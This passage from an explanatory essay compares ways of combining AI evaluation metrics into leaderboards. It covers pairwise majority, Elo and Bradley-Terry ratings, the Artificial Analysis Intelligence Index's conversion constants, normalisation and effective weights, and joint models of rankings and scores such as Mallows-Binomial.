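A suitable line runs from GPT-4 Preview through GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. If the number of metrics is odd, the median of their top-ranked systems along the line beats every rival on a majority of metrics. Here the median is GPT-4, since each of the three systems ranks first on one metric. GPT-4 beats GPT-4 Preview on the metrics where GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 ranks first, and it beats GPT-3.5 on the metrics where GPT-4 or GPT-4 Preview ranks first. With three systems, such a line exists exactly when one system never comes last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last on one metric, so there is no such line.

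The second condition, group separability, also needs an odd number of metrics. Any set of three or more systems must split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The third condition, near-consensus, is that any two metrics order at most one pair of systems differently. If any of the three conditions holds, pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

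How often the conditions hold depends strongly on what the metrics measure. The table gives percentages for sets of three metrics. The efficiency metrics are time and length.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one efficiency metric | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
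| One version of accuracy, two efficiency metrics | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The versions of accuracy differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow around a correct answer. They almost always agree, so there is little to reconcile. In the second row, the two accuracy metrics can outvote the efficiency metric whenever they agree, so the ranking is close to one based on accuracy alone. Choosing which metrics to include therefore weights them, even without numerical weights. The third row is the most relevant to metrics of different kinds. The conditions often fail there, but majorities still give a transitive ranking in four cases out of five.

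Results on OpenML, another collection, were less orderly. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classification methods on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the datasets was single-peaked and only four were group-separable. Majorities of the three metrics still ranked all seven methods on 40 datasets, and on 21 more a single method beat every other.

If there is no such winner, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. An evaluator can choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most in the application. In the running example, the shortlist is A, B and C, which are also unordered under the strict view.

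### Narrow wins and wide wins

A ranking does not record how large a win is. A's automatic score could rise from 80 to 100 or fall to 71 without changing any average rank. Ranking loses this information even when the exchange rate is not in doubt, as when every metric is the share of correct answers on a different test. This loss is also why *MedHELM*'s mean score and win rate put different models first.

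In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that language models are usually trained on human feedback in which people choose the better of two responses without recording how much better it is. In their example, one model avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, while another gives slightly better responses on two other prompts. The second model wins by two prompts to one. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 units and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

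Their theorem states that no method that uses only such choices can select the developer's most preferred model for every set of preferences and every set of available models. Suppose, for example, that one model is better on prompt 1 and the other on prompt 2. One developer cares much more about prompt 1 and another cares much more about prompt 2, so they prefer different models. Both make the same choice on each prompt, so they supply identical data, and the method must select the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices of this kind wouldn't help.

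The same argument applies to evaluation, with metrics in place of prompts. In the translation example from the previous section, the agency whose editor needs 30 minutes per grade step should choose A, and the one whose editor needs 300 minutes should choose C. Both agencies have the same rankings of the systems, so no rule based only on rankings can choose correctly for both.

Defenders of rankings can reply that the theorem assumes what is in dispute, namely that the developer has complete preferences between models and so knows how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with another. An agency that has timed its editors has this knowledge and should use it. A public leaderboard may not, and averaging the scores would then weight prompts by whatever units the scores happen to use. The theorem also proves only that rankings can't always identify the best model, not how often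 they fail.

A more practical defence is that people find it easier to say which response is better than to say by how much. Whitfill and Slocum report that earlier researchers avoided numerical feedback because they worried about noise, calibration and mental effort. In their own study, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. Annotators said that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

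This suggests that the amounts aren't just noise. But the comparison favours the first model, because it learned from the same kind of data it had to predict. The annotators also didn't actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across annotators, which treats someone who cares more about every improvement as if they were only using a smaller unit of money.

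Ignoring the size of wins also makes a leaderboard harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it to first place. They assumed that this training gives the model a perfect score on the included tasks and leaves its other scores unchanged. They repeated the calculation for each model, and the table shows the median number of tasks needed.

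| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A perfect result on a hard task can make up for weak results on several others under mean scores, but under mean win rate it counts only as first place on that task. The advantage is smaller for models that are already near the top, which have the most to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on five tasks or fewer could bring 0.98% of models to the top under mean scores, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

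These calculations also assume a fixed list of competing models. A developer can also manipulate average rank and mean win rate by entering extra models that push rivals down, as E did to B and C. This would be easy on a leaderboard like the one for BIG-Bench Hard, whose 4,507 models came from only 718 accounts. Extra entries don't change mean scores or pairwise majorities between existing models.

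### HELM's change from win rates to mean scores

HELM's developers have used both mean scores and mean win rates. In *HELM Lite*, published a year after HELM's first release in November 2022, Liang, Mai and colleagues explained why they chose mean win rate. Their metrics included the share of exactly correct answers and F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer. They granted that averages are easy to understand and meaningful in isolation, but considered averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". A win rate makes sense even if the metrics have different scales or units. Its main drawback, which they acknowledged, is that it depends on the full set of models in the comparison.

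*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) instead averaged scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but gave no reason for doing so. Its metrics were accuracy on one benchmark and grades from two language models on four others. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, also reports mean scores. The centre had explained the change from mean win rates to mean scores in March 2025, when it introduced the *HELM Capabilities* leaderboard. It said that the mean win rate depends on which models are being compared and that small variations in scores can reverse ranks.

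Both reasons are sound, but neither addresses the earlier objection to averaging different metrics. *HELM Capabilities* averages accuracy on four benchmarks with grades from 1 to 10 on a fifth, a conversation test called WildBench. It converts a grade of 1 to 0 and a grade of 10 to 1, so one point on WildBench counts as much as about 11 percentage points of accuracy on another benchmark. The announcement doesn't justify this conversion, which could affect the ranking when the leaders are close. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, a lead equivalent to roughly a quarter of a point on WildBench.

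## Turning rankings into numbers and averaging them with scores

People choosing between dozens of language models often want one number for each, but some qualities can't be measured by counting correct answers. Readers can more easily say which of two business reports they prefer than how good either one is. Many evaluators therefore collect large numbers of these preferences, convert them into a rating for each model, and average the ratings with accuracy scores.

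Repeated comparisons contain more information than a single ranking. Suppose readers prefer system X's report to Y's in 95 of 100 comparisons, and Y's to Z's in 51 of 100. A ranking puts X one place above Y and Y one place above Z, but the win frequencies show that X's lead over Y is much more secure than Y's lead over Z.

### From win frequencies to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model converts win frequencies into strengths. It assumes that odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, multiply along a chain of comparisons. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, X must beat Z at 6 to 1. The model follows in three steps:

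1. Choose any system r as a reference, and let sᵢ be the odds that system i beats r.
2. The odds that r beats system j are 1/sⱼ, so the odds that i beats j are sᵢ/sⱼ.
3. Odds of o to 1 are the same as a probability of o/(o + 1), so i beats j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If θᵢ = ln sᵢ is the strength of system i, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

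Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, express the same strengths in a different unit. A rating is R = 400 log₁₀ s plus a constant, so

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Solving the formula for the lead gives 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. A system that wins 75 of 100 comparisons leads by 191 points. With more than two systems, the evaluator chooses the strengths that make all the observed results most probable. LMArena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers to their prompt, ranks language models this way. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), LMArena also divides each vote's influence by the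 probability of selecting that pair of models, so that frequent pairings don't dominate.

Chess ratings instead change after every game, by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected result, so the order of the games matters. If X and Y both start at 1000, K is 32, and X wins the first game and Y the second, Y finishes 3 points ahead. Letting order matter is reasonable for people, whose form changes. The computer scientist Roland Daynauth points out in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) that AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once. The order of their comparisons therefore carries no information, which is a reason to estimate all strengths together.

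If the Bradley–Terry model fits, ratings are on a cardinal scale. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the predictions, and the figure of 400 only sets the unit by convention, but the ratios of the gaps between ratings are fixed. The model doesn't always fit, though. If B beats A 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, the model predicts that C beats A 69% of the time. If C actually beats A only half the time, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results, and the fitted ratings are a compromise between them.

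### What a rating gap measures

Using rank positions as scores, as average rank does, makes all gaps between adjacent systems equal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a leaderboard for office work, the systems in fourth, fifth and sixth place have Elo ratings of 1758, 1737 and 1736. The 21-point gap and the 1-point gap both become a difference of one rank, even though the 1-point gap is well within each rating's margin of error of about 10 points.

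A rating gap measures how consistently judges prefer one system, which can differ from how much better it is. If each of X's reports is identical to Y's except for having one fewer typo, careful judges will choose X every time. The rating gap that best fits these choices is then infinite, although the difference in quality is trivial. Like rankings, ratings don't record how large each win is.

Ratings also don't share a unit with accuracy. A given rating gap always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, but this doesn't determine how many correct answers the gap is worth. Converting ratings to percentages doesn't solve the problem, because there are many ways to do it. The table below converts two ratings from the AA-Briefcase leaderboard in three ways and shows how many points the gap between them would add to a composite score out of 100 if the component had a weight of 15%.

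| Conversion | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1811) | Claude Opus 5 (1653) | Effect of the gap on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected win rate against a system rated 1000 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 0.2 points |
| (Elo − 500)/2000 | 65.6% | 57.7% | 1.2 points |
| Expected win rate against a system rated 1700 | 65.5% | 43.3% | 3.3 points |

The gap counts for more than 16 times as much in the last row as in the first, even though all three conversions keep the order of the ratings and both win rates come from the same Elo formula.

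### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the conversion in the middle row for its Intelligence Index. The company calls the index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but says it may not suit every use. The calculations below use the published method for version 5.0.1, from November 2026. The company's list of evaluations now shows version 5.0.2, which, like 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations.

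Eight of the nine produce percentages. The exception is AA-Briefcase, in which models complete 91 tasks from simulated business projects and submit documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), language models grade each submission in three ways. They check it against a rubric of pass-or-fail requirements, compare its analytical quality with that of another model's submission, and compare the presentation of the two. This combination is meant to expose work that looks polished but is wrong or lacks rigour.

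The results become one Elo rating, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. The company subtracts 500, divides by 2000, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and gives it a weight of 15%. A rating of 1000 therefore contributes 3.75 points to the index, and a rating of 1811 contributes 9.8. A lead of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 index points, and the other components show what that means as an exchange rate:

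| Component | Weight | Improvement worth 0.75 index points |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 100 Elo points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 5 percentage points, or 3.5 of 70 tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 15% | 5 percentage points of the mean score |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points, or 3 of 40 problems |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points, or 75 of 1,000 questions |
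| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 15 percentage points, or 75 of 500 attempts |

Under the plain Elo formula, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. The rate can differ for Artificial Analysis, which fits a variant called Crowd-BT that also allows for unreliable judges. Random errors by judges pull win rates towards 50%, so under Crowd-BT an observed rate of 64% would imply a lead of more than 100 points.

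The divisor of 2000 determines how much a rating lead counts relative to a benchmark score. If it were 1000, a 100-point lead would add 1.5 index points, the same as a lead of 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science. The company would also have to subtract more than 500 from each rating, since otherwise every rating above 1500 would reach the limit of 1 and the best models would tie.

The divisor could affect which model comes first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. On the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1796. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, where the lowest rating is 1653, so GPT-6 Astra is at least 143 points behind. If the ratings used in the index are similar, AA-Briefcase gives Claude Opus 5.5 an advantage of at least 1.07 index points, about equal to its whole lead. A divisor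 of 4000 would halve that advantage. Whether GPT-6 Astra would then come first depends on the unrounded scores.

The index average also depends on the gaps between ratings, while a ranking by AA-Briefcase alone depends only on their order. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis changed how it fits AA-Briefcase ratings, and noted that the ratings shifted while their order stayed largely the same. Such a change could alter the index even though it would leave the AA-Briefcase ranking largely intact.

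The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, to keep index scores stable. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, notes that the leaderboard rating can change afterwards, so averaging the currently published components may not give the official total. Two models' frozen ratings can also come from different fits, made when different models were available for comparison.

### Matches made from scores

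Rubric results are already numbers: the share of checks each model passes. To merge them with the two sets of pairwise judgements, Artificial Analysis first turns them into synthetic matches. It uses a fixed rule instead of a judge to pick a winner from two models' rubric results, then estimates ratings from these wins and losses. The method thus converts a cardinal score into an order, then a rating, and then a percentage, which it averages with other percentages.

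Such a detour can lose the size of the original differences. Suppose two models have the following pass rates, and the higher rate wins each task:

| Task | X's pass rate | Y's pass rate | Winner if any lead counts | Winner if a lead must be at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | X | Tie |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | X | Tie |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | Y | Y |

Y's mean pass rate is 63%, against 47% for X. But X wins two matches out of three, which gives it a rating lead of 120 points. If small leads count as ties, and each tie as half a win, Y has the equivalent of two wins to X's one and leads by 120 points instead. Changing the rule for declaring a winner reverses the ranking, even though the rubric results stay the same.

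WildBench, the conversation test also in *HELM Capabilities*, has used such a margin. *WB-Elo Computation* explains that comparing every pair among 50 models directly would cost about $18,000, whereas grading each model separately costs $250 in total. WildBench therefore creates virtual matches from the separate grades, on 1,024 examples for each pair of models. A model wins a match if its grade is at least 3 points higher, and smaller differences count as ties to reduce noise.

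The margin makes the results depend on how the grades are coded, because recoding them can change whether two grades differ by at least 3 even if it doesn't change which is higher. If the grades are only ordinal, a recoding could therefore turn ties into wins. WildBench also starts each model at its rating on LMArena, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, or at 1000 if it has none. Because the ratings are then updated after each match, as in chess, the starting values can influence the final ones.

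### Normalisation and effective weights

A component's influence on a weighted average depends on both its weight and how far apart the systems score on it. The gap between two systems is multiplied by the weight, so if two metrics have equal weights, the one on which the systems differ more has more effect. A metric's actual influence is called its effective weight.

AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a nominal weight of 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 124 rating points on AA-Briefcase, which is worth 0.93 index points at the published ratings. It leads by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is worth 3.75 index points. For this pair, Terminal-Bench-Science has four times the influence of AA-Briefcase. Using a divisor of about 500 for the ratings would make their influence equal.

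Evaluators often try to equalise influence by normalising, which means rescaling each metric according to the results of the systems in the comparison. Min–max normalisation gives the worst system 0 and the best 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A z-score instead measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Both remove the choice of zero and unit. The codings 0/50/100 and 90/95/100, which reversed the order of A, B and C in the running example, give identical results once the evaluator normalises the grades. But the other systems in the comparison now determine the exchange rate. With the automatic scores on a min–max scale and fair, good and excellent coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, removing the last-placed system D changes the result:

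| System | Automatic score | Coded grade | Normalised score with D | Average with D | Normalised score without D | Average without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | | |

With D, the automatic scores span 25 points, and a grade step is worth half that range, 12.5 points. Without D, they span 20 points, so a step is worth 10 and A, B and C tie. Any rival that scores below 60 or above 80 makes a grade step worth more. No set of rivals can make a step worth less than 10 points, because A and C are already 20 points apart. Min–max normalisation can therefore never put A ahead of C in this example.

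The z-score behaves similarly. When D is included, a grade step is worth 11.6 points of automatic score, so the order is again C, B, A. Removing D lowers the value of a grade step to 10 points, and A, B and C tie. In the terms of the impossibility theorem for independent scales, normalising satisfies invariance for interval scales but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Neither method corrects uneven spacing between grades. Coding fair, good and excellent as 0, 0.95 and 1 still puts B first, because rescaling still lets the evaluator choose where "good" falls between the other two grades.

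Equal influence isn't always desirable either. If every system scores between 98.0% and 98.4% on one test and between 20% and 80% on another, min–max normalisation makes 0.4 percentage points on the first count as much as 60 on the second. This may suit evaluators who want to separate the leaders, but it magnifies a difference that is negligible to a user who cares about correct answers.

A composite can also adjust its weights for each system. Vyas, in *LLM Benchmarks*, combines four scores, including the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Vyas rescales the ECI to match the mean and standard deviation of the weighted average of the other three scores, so that its original unit doesn't determine its influence. The ECI has a weight of 30%, which is reduced in proportion to the width of the confidence interval (the range of plausible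 values) around each model's estimate.

Giving less weight to uncertain estimates means that different models get different formulas, so a model can rank below another that it matches or beats on every score. Suppose X has a rescaled ECI of 90, Y has 85, and both have 50 on everything else. If X's interval is half as wide as the whole range of ECI scores, its ECI gets a weight of 15%. If Y's is a tenth as wide as the range, its ECI gets 27%. X then scores 56 and Y 59.5, so Y ranks higher. This couldn't happen if every model had the same positive weights.

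The constants 500 and 2000 in the Artificial Analysis index avoid both problems. They amount to min–max normalisation with fixed limits of 500 and 2500, whatever models are tested. A very weak new model wouldn't change the value of a rating point, and the same formula applies to every model.

### Voters who want different things

Even a stable conversion is of limited use if the rating has no clear meaning for the people it is meant to guide. Haghtalab and colleagues object that the Bradley–Terry model assigns each language model a single quality regardless of who is voting. Users differ in whether they want short or thorough answers and in whether they value safety or creativity. These differences may be so large that no single quality explains everyone's choices.

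They illustrate this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten equally large groups each have a different ranking, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models in both populations, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier one. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the same ratings for both populations, with a highest and f lowest.

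In the second population, a user who tries the top three models will find a favourite among them. In the first, 40% of users will find only the three models they like least. More votes wouldn't reveal this difference if the leaderboard uses only the vote totals for each pair of models.

In the same example, if every pair meets equally often, the fitted model predicts that a beats b about 53% of the time and f about 66% of the time, although both true figures are 60%. In Elo terms, a leads f by about 118 points. With the Artificial Analysis index's conversion, that lead would add about 0.9 points to a's total, even for the 40% of users in the first population who consider a the worst model.

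In 2017, Aziz and colleagues proposed local stability as a criterion for electing committees, and Haghtalab and colleagues apply it to leaderboards. The top k models on a leaderboard are locally stable if there is no other model that more than 1/k of users prefer to all k. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. A leaderboard could satisfy the criterion at k = 3 by moving f into the top three.

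To see whether the problem arises in practice, they simulated users from about 140,000 LMArena comparisons. They took the 20 highest-rated models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, ranked the models in each category, and generated users whose preferences varied randomly around these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry leaderboard were unstable. With more variation, only the top five were unstable, and with the most variation, they found no instability. The two methods that Haghtalab and colleagues designed to represent large groups of users were stable throughout.

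This shows that realistic differences between categories are enough to cause the problem, but not how many real users a leaderboard neglects. Each simulated user belongs to one category, whereas a real person may ask for both code and poems. The violations also occurred at only two shortlist sizes. The objection is different for AA-Briefcase, where three language models judge the pairwise comparisons. Its ratings summarise those models' preferences, which a reader with other priorities has no particular reason to share.

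Defenders of a composite can accept this and still argue for publishing one. Anyone who picks a model has to trade presentation against correct answers, and fixed, published constants at least make the trade-off visible. A reader who thinks 100 Elo points are worth 10 percentage points of accuracy can double the contribution and recalculate the scores. The same defence applies to a stated exchange rate between sentences and grades, and in both cases it doesn't justify the particular rate chosen. Artificial Analysis says its fixed range keeps contributions stable, and that it may change the constants to maintain "meaningful differentiation" between models. These are reasons to want a usable spread of scores, but they don't explain why winning 64% of comparisons should be worth 3.5 more research tasks.

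The promise of stability also holds only within a version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had held back updates to keep the index steady during major model launches, but then added AA-Briefcase because the field was moving so quickly. For GDPval-AA, another Elo component at the time, the company anchored the scale to human experts at 1000 in June 2026, switched the anchor to a DeepSeek model at 1600 in September, and dropped the test from the index in October. Version 5.0 kept the same Elo conversion but changed the choice of tests and their weighting. With that version, the top model's lead over the best open-weights model (one that its developer publishes for download or plans to) grew from 3 points to 12.

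## Estimating one quality from ratings and rankings together

An index needs a conversion rate between rating points and correct answers because they measure different attributes. When two instruments measure the same attribute, a statistician can estimate from the data how their readings are related. For example, if a judge grades a set of essays for quality and then ranks them, a statistician can use the grades and the ranking together to estimate the essays' underlying quality.

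If a judge grades essay X above Y but ranks Y first, at least one of these judgements is wrong, and more judgements can help find the error. But if X has more correct sentences and Y has better style, both measurements may be right. Joint estimation treats disagreement as error, so it suits two measures of the same attribute.

Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, explain why collecting both scores and rankings can be worthwhile. Scores often tie, and one judge's 5 out of 10 may be another's 7. Rankings separate items of similar quality but don't show how close they are.

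In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues tested this approach on a quantity with a known true value, the number of dots in an image. Participants ranked images by the number of dots and also guessed the numbers. Combining the rankings and guesses consistently gave better orderings than applying voting rules to the rankings alone. In a later experiment, reported in *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates*, people contradicted themselves more often when they made the two judgements separately, but their estimates were better, so a contradiction is no reason to discard either answer.

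### Balancing two penalties in a paper competition

In *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021) applied joint estimation to a 2007 student paper competition in operations management. Each of the 63 judges read only three to five of the 58 papers, scored them on six attributes and ranked them. The estimation used the rankings and the 1-to-10 scores for contribution to the field.

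Their method looks for the collective scores that minimise the sum of two penalties:

- The rating penalty compares gaps. If a judge puts one paper 3 points above another and the collective scores put it 1 point above, the error is 2 points. A lenient judge who adds 2 points to every paper leaves all the gaps unchanged.
- The ranking penalty counts the pairs of papers that the collective scores put in the opposite order to the judge's ranking. A tie in only one of the two orders counts as half a reversal. On its own, this penalty leads to a version of the Kemeny ranking for judges who have each seen only some of the papers.

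Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno scale each penalty to run from 0 to 1 for every judge, then add the two with equal weight. They note that other weights may suit other decisions. Under their formulas, for a judge with four papers, one reversed pair adds the same penalty as a 12-point error in the gap between two papers. Equal weighting therefore also sets an exchange rate between the two kinds of error, and scaling both penalties to the same range doesn't justify that rate.

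Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they solved an approximation. It applies no penalty if the higher-ranked paper leads by at least one point, and a larger penalty the further the lead falls short of that. This penalty gives the rankings a unit that the judges did not supply.

The rankings helped to settle the order of papers 14 and 54:

| | Paper 14 | Paper 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from its judges | 6, 6, 7, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 6, 7 |
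| Ranks from the same judges | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 1, 1 |
| Mean score | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Collective score from ratings alone | 7.5 (joint highest) | 7 |
| Collective place from rankings alone | Joint 9th | Joint 3rd |
| Collective score and place from both | 6, joint 8th | 7, joint 2nd |

Papers 14 and 54 each received a 5, but paper 14's came from a judge whose scores averaged 7.0, while paper 54's came from a judge whose scores averaged 3.6 and who ranked the paper first. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno divided each score by the judge's average, which put paper 54 ahead by 1.28 to 1.10. Subtracting the average instead, which doesn't require the rating scale to have a fixed zero, also favours paper 54, by 1.10 points to 0.25.

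This supports the combined result but doesn't prove it correct. A judge with only five papers may have a low average because those papers were weak. The rankings and scores may also have measured different things, since judges ranked whole papers but scored only their contribution to the field. If a judge ranked a paper first for its clear writing, the method would penalise the mismatch between ranking and score even though the judge made no error.

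### The Mallows–Binomial model

Pearce and Erosheva replace penalties with probabilities. Their Mallows–Binomial model, designed for panels that award research grants, gives each proposal j a true quality pⱼ between 0 and 1, where lower is better. This quality affects the data in two ways:

- **Scores.** A judge's score xⱼ is a whole number from 0 (best) to M. It varies like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pⱼ, so its expected value is M × pⱼ.
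- **Rankings.** Sorting the proposals by pⱼ gives the consensus order. If a judge's ranking reverses d pairs of that order, its probability is proportional to e^(−θd). A larger θ means that judges agree more closely.

The model assumes that, given the true qualities, errors in the scores and rankings are independent. The probability of everything one judge reports is therefore a product:

P = [e^(−θd) / ψ(θ)] × ∏ⱼ C(M, xⱼ) pⱼ^xⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^(M − xⱼ)

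Here ψ(θ) makes the probabilities of all possible rankings add up to 1, and C(M, xⱼ) counts the ways to get xⱼ heads in M tosses. Multiplying over the judges gives the likelihood, and the estimates are the qualities and θ that maximize it.

The model must settle cases where ratings and rankings conflict. For example, suppose ten judges score proposals X and Y from 0 to 4, where lower is better. Y has the better mean score (1.0 versus 1.4 for X), but eight of the ten judges rank X first.

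1. If Y is better, the best-fitting qualities are the mean scores divided by 4, or 0.35 for X and 0.25 for Y. Eight rankings contradict this order, so the model can do no better than treat the rankings as coin tosses, with θ close to 0 and a probability of 0.5 for each.
2. If X is better, its quality value can't be higher than Y's, and the best fit gives both 0.30. The best θ is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives each judge a probability of 0.8 of ranking X first.
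3. The observed scores are 1.6 times as probable in the first case. The observed rankings are 6.9 times as probable in the second, since 0.8⁸ × 0.2² is 6.9 times 0.5¹⁰. Overall, the second case fits 4.3 times as well, so the model ranks X first but estimates that the two are practically equal.

Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, give a similar example with 16 judges. Fourteen judges rank proposal 1 first, but two score it so badly that proposal 2 has the better mean score. The model also ranks proposal 1 first, though it estimates a quality of 0.156 for both proposals.

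Nobody has to state how many points a reversed ranking is worth, because the model compares both kinds of evidence by their probability. The exchange rate is now part of the assumptions about error. Suppose the same ten judges score from 0 to 40 instead, and the mean scores are 14 and 10. The relative difference is the same, but the result reverses:

| | Scores from 0 to 4 | Scores from 0 to 40 |
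|---|---|---|
| Scores favour Y by | 1.6 to 1 | 119 to 1 |
| Rankings favour X by | 6.9 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| Both together favour | X, by 4.3 to 1 | Y, by 17 to 1 |

The model treats a score out of 40 as the result of 40 coin tosses, which makes it count as ten times as informative as a score out of 4. Whether that is right depends on how precisely judges use the finer scale. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* instead sets the relative weight of preferences and scores explicitly. Its model of language models' ability raises the likelihood of the pairwise preferences to the power ω and that of the ordinal scores to the power 1 − ω, with ω set to 0.5 in the paper's experiments.

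Pearce and Erosheva applied their model to a panel of nine judges and 18 proposals at the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The scale ran from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, so M is 40. After the panel discussed and scored the proposals, seven judges privately ranked their top six. Each contradicted their own scores on between 2 and 22 pairs of proposals. The combined order was similar to the one from scores alone, but proposal 5 moved ahead of proposal 9 because of its rankings, despite having a marginally worse mean score.

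In another of the institute's panels, with 28 proposals, Gallo and colleagues found that the rankings broke two ties and reordered the proposals in 9th to 12th place. The top three stayed the same, and the programme had historically funded about three proposals from a panel of this size.

### Ratings from reviewers with unknown scales

The Mallows–Binomial model assumes that all reviewers use the scores in the same way. A common correction assumes that each reviewer's scores differ from the true values only by a constant or a multiplier, but real distortions can be more complicated. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that even then the scores can contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded.

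In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, and chance decides who gets which. Each reviewer may distort the true values by any strictly increasing function. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so there are no rankings to use, and a method based on rankings can only guess. Wang and Shah instead choose the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(g)) / 2

where g is the gap between the two scores and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as g/(1 + g). The larger the gap, the more likely the rule is to choose the higher score.

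For example, suppose the papers' true values are 0.8 and 0.3. Reviewer 1 reports true values, and reviewer 2 adds 1.

| Who gets the better paper | Its score | The other paper's score | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5, misleading | 33% |
| Reviewer 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5, correct | 80% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 57% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right 50% of the time.

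The advantage doesn't depend on these numbers. If we count a gap as positive when it favours the better paper, the gaps under the two assignments add up to

[f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)]

where f₁ and f₂ are the reviewers' scales. Both brackets are positive because both scales are increasing. If one assignment produces a misleading gap, the other must therefore produce a larger correct one, and the rule relies more on larger gaps.

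Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists, with each reviewer scoring a random pair of items. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, their method recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

The proof assumes that assignment is random and that each item has one true value, which all reviewers perceive. The decision must also be randomised, because no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing in the two-paper case, as Wang and Shah show. An author might reasonably object to a rejection that depended partly on a random draw.

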